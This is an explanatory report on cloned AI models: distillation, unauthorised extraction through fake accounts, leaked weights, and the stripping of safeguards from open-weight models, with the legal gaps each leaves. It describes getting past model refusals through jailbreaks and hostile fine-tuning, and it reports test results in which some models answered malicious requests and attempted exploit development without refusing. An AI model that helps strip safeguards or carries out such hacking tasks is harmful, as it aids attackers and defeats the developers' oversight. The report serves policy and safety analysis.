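# Cloned AI models without safeguards: what the law covers and what it misses

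## What is copied, what is removed, and what counts as a gap

A cloned AI model reproduces some or all of another model's abilities and is controlled by someone other than the original developer. Cloning concerns lawmakers because the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on work that the copier gets cheaply, and because the copy may lack the safeguards that stopped the original from helping with, say, a cyberattack. A stripped model is a copy or altered version that lacks some or all of those safeguards. Most of the legal concepts that might apply (authorship, secrecy, contract, product) are older than the technology, and how well they fit depends on what someone copied and what they removed.

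### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over trillions of words of text until the model produces useful answers, and the trained weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. Toner (2026) says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means changing how it behaves by training it further on data they choose.

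With a closed model, the developer keeps the file containing the model's weights. Customers send requests to the operator's servers, through an app or from their own software via a programming interface (API), and receive only the answers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, usually under a licence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to full release of weights, data and code. At one of the levels in between, for example, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-5 without giving them its weights. "Open-weight" is a more accurate term than the common "open source" for models such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, because their developers did not publish the training data and code along with the weights.

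A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterward. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) give two examples from OpenAI in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

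### Teacher and student

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose a software company wants a small model that can answer questions about tax forms. It writes 50,000 questions, sends them to a large, expensive model, and stores the answers. It then trains a small model on the question-answer pairs, adjusting the weights slightly whenever the model's answer differs from the stored one. After enough training, the student answers tax questions much as the teacher does and costs far less to run. The company never sees the teacher's weights. If the teacher answered all 50,000 questions, the student's training data contains no examples of refusals.

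Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Toner told the senators that today it often just means prompting one model to produce training data for another. Developers routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academics also distil commercial models for research, which developers largely accept as long as nobody is building a commercial rival. Even *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a joint warning from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes distillation as legitimate and useful.

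Model extraction means querying a closed model without its owner's permission in order to reproduce its abilities in another model. Computer scientists often define the term by what the copier does and put less emphasis on permission. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes extraction as an attack that replicates the function of a "target model" in a "substitute model". For a lawyer, most of the question is whether the copier had permission, and that can depend on the copier's purpose alone. The 50,000 tax questions look the same on the teacher's servers whether a university sends them for a paper or a competitor sends them for a product.

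### Three routes to a copy

Copying a model through its answers gives the copier a substitute for the original. Toner was firm that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale. The copier still needs their own training operation, and uses the teacher's answers to speed up or skip parts of it. That may be enough to hurt the original developer, because a customer who wants tax answers does not care whose weights produced them. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of ways to protect models and training data, notes that a student model can become a functional substitute even though its maker never had the original parameters.

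Someone who obtains stolen or leaked weights has the model itself, with all of its abilities, without needing a research team, months of work or the money to train it. They can modify it as they like and run it without an account that the company could close. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it did record other break-ins at leading AI companies. Unauthorised use of a closed model is less serious, because the intruder can query the model only until the company finds and closes the account. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a report that a group had gained access through an outside vendor to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies. Anthropic said it was investigating.

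The third route starts from weights that are already public. The copier usually has a legal right to the file, pays nothing for it, and only has to alter it. How hard that is depends on the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, let alone to retrain, so they expect well-resourced actors to pose most of the danger at the frontier. But after one person has altered a model and uploaded the result, anyone else can download it without knowing how the alteration works.

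### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Some safeguards are built into the model's weights. A developer can leave texts on dangerous subjects out of the training data, or train the model to decline certain requests. The rest are external, part of the service the operator runs around the model: filters that block some requests and answers, staff who look for suspicious patterns of use, identity checks, and the power to close an account. This distinction matters for much of what follows because a copy of the weights includes the built-in safeguards but not the external ones.

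Copying a model does not copy its external safeguards. These are separate programs and people on the operator's side of the connection, so neither the model's weights nor a collection of its answers contains them. Someone who steals a closed model's weights does not get its filters with them. A developer who publishes open weights can also publish a filter, which Casper and colleagues think is valuable, but anyone who runs the model can easily switch it off. Someone selling a distilled copy could set up their own filters, but would have to want to. The original model's filters affect a distilled copy only indirectly, by keeping the answers they blocked out of its training data.

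Whether a clone keeps the original's built-in safeguards depends on how it was made. An exact copy of the weights initially refuses whatever the original refused. Fine-tuning can then weaken those refusals, either deliberately or, as Tse and colleagues warn, by accident. A student model trained on the original's answers has only the refusals it learned in its own training.

A copy can count as stripped of safeguards even if nobody has tampered with it. A leaked copy of a closed model may still produce a refusal when a user asks how to make a poison, but no one monitors the user who rephrases the request two hundred times, or can close that user's account.

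### Four cases

The law is easier to test on particular people than on routes. These four people are invented, though the first closely follows Anthropic's accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

1. A foreign laboratory opens thousands of accounts under false names, questions a closed model through them, and trains a rival model on the answers. It then publishes the rival's weights. The rival refuses less than the original did.
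2. A hobbyist downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals and uploads the result to a public hosting site.
3. The weights of a closed model leak, and strangers put up copies ("mirrors") on servers in several countries.
4. A paying customer, under its own name, trains a competing product on a closed model's answers, which the terms of service forbid. It sells the product without safeguards.

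Cases 1 and 4 involve the same technique, but the customer in case 4 has a known name and address and signed an agreement, while the laboratory in case 1 used fake identities. Case 2 may not have involved any wrongful taking. Case 3 clearly did, but the people running the mirrors had no part in it, and whoever did may never be identified.

### Investment and safety

Companies tend to present their interest in protecting their investment together with the public's interest in avoiding harm. In its post, Anthropic complains that a competitor can acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, and warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development. Both points may be right, but they are separate, and Anthropic has a financial interest in the first.

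If the customer in case 4 settles the dispute by paying a royalty, the developer is compensated, but the product stays on sale without safeguards. If a regulator instead orders the customer to install good filters, the public is safer, but the developer has still lost the same amount of business. In case 2, safety is almost the only interest at stake, because the developer had already given the weights away. A distilled copy with excellent safeguards would harm only the developer's investment.

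Protecting intellectual property can also conflict with the public interest. Toner asked Congress not to let worries about intellectual property become an excuse for withholding information about what AI models can do and how risky they are. Keeping weights closed doesn't always serve the public either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recognises that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards, while others might hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power if kept closed.

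### Four ways for the law to miss

Unregulated copying or alteration of a model is a regulatory gap only if it causes harm, and much of it does not. For example, there is no gap when a security researcher removes a model's safeguards to study how it fails and keeps the altered model on a laboratory machine. The law can fail to cover a harm in four ways.

There may be no rule against removing a model's safeguards. If the licence in case 2 allows modification and the hobbyist's country has no statute on removing refusals, the upload breaks no rule, whatever a later user does with the model. Technical catalogues of attacks had a similar gap. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) compared its own list of attacks with two widely used American ones, from the standards agency NIST and from MITRE's ATLAS project. Both American lists had an entry for model extraction, but neither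 had one for adversarial fine-tuning, the hostile retraining of a model.

A rule may exist but bind the wrong person, or someone no court can reach. A duty to correct a dangerous model makes sense for the operator of a closed service but achieves little against a developer whose open weights someone else has altered. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be responsible for such modified models, and Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through many hands in several jurisdictions. In case 1, the plainer example, the laboratory's conduct may well be unlawful in the developer's country, but a judgment there would have little effect if the laboratory has no assets or staff in that country.

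Proof can be missing even when a rule applies and the defendant is known. In case 4, the developer can show that its customer sent a great many questions, but it cannot easily show what the customer did with the answers. The training data is on the customer's machines, and the two models may resemble each other only because both learned from the same public text. Marking one's own weights does not solve this. *Watermark Basins* (2026), a paper on detecting distilled models, observes that the classical methods assume the owner marked the suspect model itself, whereas the owner of the original model (the teacher) never trained the copy (the student).

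Last, the law may have no remedy that undoes the harm. In case 3, a court can order the hosts to delete the weights, and damages might compensate the developer if the leaker can pay, but neither order removes copies that other people have already downloaded. Deletion is still worth ordering because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removal from the big hosting platforms is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

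## How much of a model can be copied through its answers

American companies and the US government have accused six Chinese AI firms of questioning closed models on a huge scale to train their own. One of these accusations is the basis for case 1, the foreign laboratory with thousands of false accounts. The accusers describe in detail how many questions the firms asked and how they hid who was asking. They say much less about how far the answers improved the firms' models, and experts disagree about that.

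### What the companies reported

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three firms: over 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the firms went through resellers that run networks of fake accounts. One reseller had more than 20,000 of these accounts open at once and mixed the firms' questions with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

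The firms sought different abilities. MiniMax concentrated on coding tasks that a model carries out over many steps, using other software. Moonshot sought the same coding abilities, along with data analysis and the ability to interpret images. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide and write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

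Anthropic says it identified the firms with high confidence from internet addresses, account metadata and, in Moonshot's case, a match with the public profiles of senior staff. It did not publish the records. In June it made a larger accusation, telling two senators that operators linked to Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts in about six weeks (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

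In February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs automatically and had disguised their traffic by sending it through third parties, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The same month, Google disclosed an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*. That is less than 1% of the number Anthropic attributed to MiniMax.

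### The US government's accusations and the replies

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's new Fable model to build Kimi K3, an open-weight model released the week before. Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) notes that he did not explain how the government knew this. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's technical innovations instead.

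Moonshot did not reply to Johnson before publication, but one of its employees, Randy Xia, answered Kratsios online. Xia wrote sarcastically that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Chinese news item, reports the exchange. But Freifeld reported that Anthropic had switched off Fable worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June, so some people had access to it before the July release. It is unclear how long they had it or whether Moonshot was among them.

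China's Ministry of Commerce replied five days after Kratsios. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. The spokesperson said Washington had ignored the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it did not name any.

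In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA extended the accusation to six firms, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three that Anthropic had named in February. (Z.AI co-wrote the risk framework for open-weight models cited earlier.) The agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' development strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. If that is right, Xia's point about timing answers only a small part of the case against Moonshot, since it could have trained on most of the 18 models long before July.

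None of the six firms responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered them.

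Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. American and Chinese regulators discussed the matter in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story. The Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual-property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

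### Sixteen million exchanges in proportion

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each of the 16 million exchanges ran to 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, they would total 16 billion tokens. A large model might train on 15 trillion tokens, so the extracted text would equal about 0.1% of that amount.

The assumption of 1,000 tokens per exchange may be far too low, because a coding task can fill many pages. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* That gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, or between 1% and 3% of the same training set. The US agencies wrote of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests", quoted in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves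 US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Taken literally, that phrase fits the lower assumption better, but it is too vague to show which is right.

| Accused firm | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens at 1,000 per exchange | Tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 to 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 130 to 325 billion |
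| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 28.8 billion | 288 to 720 billion |

Comparison with 15 trillion makes even the higher figures look misleadingly small, because developers train a model in stages. In the first and longest, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but follows instructions badly. In post-training, developers train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then have it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning).

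A teacher's answers are most useful for fine-tuning, which uses much less data. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set held 20 billion tokens, so 16 billion would make up most of a set that size. Lambert thought multiplying such a set by ten would be very reasonable, and that the amounts Moonshot and MiniMax took could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. A strong model can also write, on request, thousands of complete records of a kind that is rare on the web, such as an expert finding a fault in a large program, trying three repairs and testing each one.

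Developers have worked with far fewer than 16 billion tokens. AsiaOne describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was paying for an expensive query once and reusing the answer in training many times.

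A copier can also use another model to write training tasks and grade answers. Anthropic says that some of the prompts were meant to produce tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning. The copier's model then works out its own solutions, and the teacher model supplies only the tasks. When DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, it got judgments on answers that could have come from DeepSeek's own model. Measuring only the amount of copied text would miss much of the value of these tasks and judgments.

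### What the answers leave out

Collecting the teacher's answers, however many, does not give the copier the teacher's weights. Countless sets of weights could produce the 50,000 answers about tax forms that the company collected, and nothing in the text shows which set the teacher has. The student starts with its own weights, often different in number and arrangement, and training on the answers makes it behave more like the teacher on similar questions. On other subjects, such as chemistry, the student relies on whatever it learned elsewhere.

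Commercial access also hides information that would make copying more efficient. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, perhaps 60% for "income" and 25% for "tax". In the original form of distillation, the student model learned to match all of these probabilities. Someone using a closed model through its API usually sees only the token the model outputs. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that this makes the technical form of knowledge distillation impossible with such models.

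Many models also write out long working notes, called reasoning traces, before they answer, and developers often hide them. Sources disagree about how much of this reasoning copiers have obtained. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says that copiers do extract reasoning tokens by getting around the API's intended behaviour, and that the data would otherwise be very hard to train on. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, sees no evidence that copiers obtain full non-public reasoning. Anthropic's account falls somewhere between the two. It describes Moonshot *attempting* to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces, and DeepSeek asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer. A model can respond to such a request by inventing a plausible explanation, which may be good training material even though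 it isn't a record of how the model reached the answer.

A student can nonetheless overtake its teacher. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one time ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from Opus. The student's developer can choose the best answers, combine several teachers and add further training. A copier who starts from answers can therefore build a model better than the original, but doing so takes a lot of work.

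### The dispute over how much it helps

Anthropic argues that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. A US official told Reuters that the US government regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. The September advisory also challenged DeepSeek's best-known figure, the $5.6 million that one of its models reportedly cost to train. According to The Next Web, the agencies wrote that this figure excludes the cost of data acquired through malicious distillation.

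The firms' behaviour is the best support for this view. A company would not hide behind thousands of accounts, or redirect half its traffic the day after a new model appears, if it considered the data worthless. Distillation would also be especially attractive in China, where American export controls limit the supply of advanced chips. Interconnects describes it as a shortcut to more computing power, since the teacher model's owner runs the computers that produce the data, and getting access to a banned API is far easier than smuggling chips.

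None of this shows how much the student model improved. A Just Security article arguing for sanctions against the three firms concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside. Anthropic also has a stake in a high estimate because it supports export controls on chips. Its post argues that people who cite Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed are overlooking distillation.

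Toner, who directs a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, accepts that there is strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models, and that doing so helps them. But she told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the main factor in their progress, and that several others, legitimate and illegitimate, mattered at least as much. She said that Chinese scientists are innovative and that American companies also lose secrets to hackers and insiders. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design had contributed alongside distillation.

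Lambert's doubts are more technical and vary by firm. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, probably the work of a small team that the rest of the company knew little about. The Moonshot and MiniMax figures impressed him more, though he still would not call distillation a crucial factor in those firms' post-training results. Using another model's answers well is a research problem. Developers have seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make the student worse, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert writes that the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo, two leading open projects, had great difficulty updating their methods to use the strongest models, and that a smaller, less obvious model often worked best.

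Lambert also thinks that distillation is losing importance as reinforcement learning takes up more of post-training. At that stage the student has to learn from its own attempts, not another model's, and the copier has to generate those attempts on its own machines, which takes up most of the computing. The analyst Ben Thompson had argued that distillation was becoming more important because Chinese laboratories were using American models during reinforcement learning. Lambert replied that using Fable as a grader would cost too much and help too little, and that Anthropic had reported very few samples for this purpose. He thought Fable 5 had probably arrived too late to serve as a teacher for K3 at all.

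He does expect distillation to help a lot when a firm enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American laboratories are far ahead. A firm with no training data for such problems could collect a set of them, have a frontier model solve them and fine-tune on the solutions. This would give it a starting point, with most of the post-training still to do. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) rejects the idea that Chinese progress would stall without access to American models. The essay likewise finds distillation helpful for a "cold start" in reasoning but far from the main driver.

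Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek made by far the fewest exchanges of the three firms in Anthropic's figures, yet its models are among China's most powerful. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only one teacher model and only the traffic that Anthropic detected. Two months later, the US agencies alleged that DeepSeek had also used two versions of Gemini, five of ChatGPT and one of Grok, so its total number of exchanges could be many times what Anthropic detected.

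A proper test would give two identical copies of a model the same further training, except that one would learn from the closed model's answers and the other from a strong open-weight model's. The comparison should include an open-weight model because a firm that loses access to Claude can turn to one. Any difference in the copies' scores would be the gain from using the closed model. If the second copy did nearly as well, extraction would add little, even if the firm took billions of tokens. Sokhansanj wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study similar questions, including whether existing open-weight models could provide the same uplift and whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities.

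Until someone runs such tests, the nearest substitutes are forecasts of what would happen if extraction stopped. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for the independent laboratories and milder for the big technology companies, which have rich data of their own. Kratsios has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). His argument is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole model has been stolen, since a laboratory with a complete copy would not need to keep extracting from the original.

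The public evidence supports the claim that extraction helps, probably a lot for particular skills, but not the claim that it is the main reason for Chinese progress. How much it contributes will also differ between copiers. The laboratory in case 1 is building a general model, and has to supply the pre-training, the machines and most of the post-training itself. The customer in case 4 may have to supply far less. If its product only has to answer questions about tax forms, it can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on the closed model's answers. Those answers may be most of what its own customers are paying for.

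## Whether safeguards survive copying and modification

Government testers have found weak safeguards in several models from firms accused of distillation, but they did not examine whether copying caused the weakness. Policy papers often assume that copied models lack safeguards. Anthropic warned that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep them, and an August 2026 article in Just Security calls the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak". A legislator would want to know whether copying weakens safeguards before banning it for safety reasons.

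### Whether a student learns its teacher's refusals

The answers about tax forms contained no refusals for the student to learn from. A copier who asks about forbidden subjects will get some refusals, but has little reason to train the student on them. Most of a student's refusals therefore come from its own developer, who may train it to refuse before or after the copying.

A student model can pick up some of its teacher's traits unnoticed. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a student on the lists. The student came to prefer owls too. This worked when both models had started from the same weights, and generally failed when they were built on different ones. A laboratory that trains its own model on Claude's coding answers starts from different weights, so its model probably won't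 pick up Claude's caution from the code.

Models from the accused firms differ a good deal in how much they refuse, which suggests that distillation does not reliably strip safeguards. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. The testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests under the jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

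Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better the following summer, and "consistently weak" is too strong a description of its results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model with 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The requests were made plainly, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It was weaker on biology, where it answered sensitive questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

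Neither evaluation isolates the effect of distillation. The two-copy comparison suggested earlier for measuring abilities could do so if the testers also counted refusals. Sokhansanj has asked CAISI to study whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them. For now, each developer's own safety training explains the difference between DeepSeek and GLM at least as well as anything the two firms may have copied.

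A teacher model's refusals may also offer less protection than they seem to. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that an unguarded model can get better at hazardous tasks when it is trained on a guarded model's harmless answers.

### What the models did when asked to hack

Few criminal hackers state their intentions, and much of their work looks the same as a security researcher's. CAISI therefore also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test. Each task supplies a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model must build the most powerful attack it can from that flaw. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the tasks. Its training had evidently taught it to recognise bad intentions in a request, but these tasks did not state any.

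Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Kratsios said was built by distilling Fable, behaved the same way. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it together in July 2026 and reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

K3 attempted the exploits but was not especially good at them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for leading American models. K3 did not achieve the test's most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

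The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for actions likely to set off an alarm, so the result applies best to small, badly protected businesses.

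Distillation may explain K3's shortfall, as The Decoder's headline suggested, because the copier collects few examples of exploits if the teacher's filters block requests for them. But Moonshot closed much of the gap within months. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests on three new networks with stronger defences, including real-time antivirus software. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one of them in three attempts out of ten and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once, and neither model completed the hardest network. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to jailbreak or modify it.

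| Model | Testers and date | Willingness to help | Hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | CAISI, September 2025 | Answered 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak; American models 8% | CAISI found the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, well behind the best American one |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Refused most openly malicious requests, but none of 10 exploit tasks | 21.4% on ExploitBench; Claude Mythos Preview 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7% |
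| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Safeguards did not prevent hacking attempts | Step 17 of 32 on a simulated network; leading American models step 28.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, December 2026 | Refused nothing | 3 of 10 attacks completed on a defended network; Claude Mythos 5 completed 2 |

### Changes to the weights

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as Z.AI released it, so it measured the model's refusals before anyone had altered them. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. When a model's weights are public, removing its refusals takes few resources, and hosting sites already carry many models altered this way. Refusal training mostly changes how a model tends to use its knowledge and leaves the knowledge itself in the weights, so further training can reverse the change.

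Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to undo, without much success. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues wrote in *Deep Ignorance* in 2025 that existing methods struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. They instead tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing texts related to biological threats from the training data. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights.

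The filtered models knew much less than unfiltered ones about the dangerous subjects and did as well on everything else the researchers measured. The protection held up substantially through as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier methods had survived. But it failed when the researchers supplied the missing information along with a question, as a search tool might, because the models could then use it. The models were also far smaller than Kimi K3, which has nearly three trillion weights, and a larger model may be better at working out what its developers left out.

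Moonshot has since tried filtering on a model of that size. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general coding. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these cuts.

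Filtering doubled the failure rate but still left a model that can do four-fifths of the tasks. AISI's results a few weeks later are consistent with this, since the model that matched Mythos 5 was the filtered one. Filtering is probably poorly suited to removing hacking skills. Making a biological weapon depends on particular facts and procedures that a developer can leave out, but knowing software well enough to repair it involves knowing a great deal about how to break it. To remove those skills, Moonshot would have had to remove much of what its customers want.

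Moonshot's comparison measured how much ability the filtering removed, but not how quickly someone could restore that ability by training the published weights on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues measured this, but only for biology and only in small models. A law requiring durable safeguards, as some proposals would, could therefore set a demanding standard for knowledge of biological threats sooner than for hacking.

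### Without filters and monitoring

The external safeguards are often the largest loss when a model is copied. CAISI's method gives some idea of how much American developers rely on them. To measure how well the American models could hack, the testers used versions with the external safeguards switched off, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Those versions scored as high as 57.2% on ExploitBench with their built-in safeguards still in place.

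For the separate tests of safeguards, CAISI turned the American models' filters back on and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without filters. These tests fairly show what a member of the public can get from each model, but they are a poor way to compare the models' training, because some of GLM-5.2's weakness on biology may come from the missing filters. CAISI did not test Z.AI's own online service and notes that results there might differ. Anzen Research, which audited Kimi K3, found that the service provider's filter was one of several factors that could each change its safety estimates several-fold.

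An operator can also update a filter the day after someone discovers a new jailbreak. Martin (2026) explains in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can watch for dangerous requests and block them. Moonshot cannot watch for or block dangerous requests that people send to downloaded copies of K3.1 Pro.

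The leak in case 3 could therefore do more damage than it might seem, even though the copies keep all the built-in safeguards. A developer who expects to keep a model behind filters may have trained it to refuse only the worst requests and relied on the filters to block the rest. The mirrors would offer the model without those filters. The publisher of an open-weight model at least knows beforehand that people will be able to run it without filters, and can decide what to leave out of training.

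### Whether a missing safeguard adds danger

Refusal rates do not measure how much danger a model adds. Researchers call this added danger uplift, which is the difference between what someone can do with the model and what they could have done without it. A model that answers every question about nerve agents is harmless if its answers are wrong, and adds little danger if anyone could already get the same help from another model. CAISI's biology test scored whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answer was accurate.

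Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how much danger the release would add. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. The trained model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI considered below its threshold for high risk. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI cited these results in deciding to publish the weights.

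K3.1 Pro's score looks less alarming when compared with that of another open model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, nearly five points higher. An attacker who could already download V4.1-Flash gains little from K3.1 Pro, at least on this measure. Moonshot says it aimed to avoid pushing the frontier of hacking ability with open weights.

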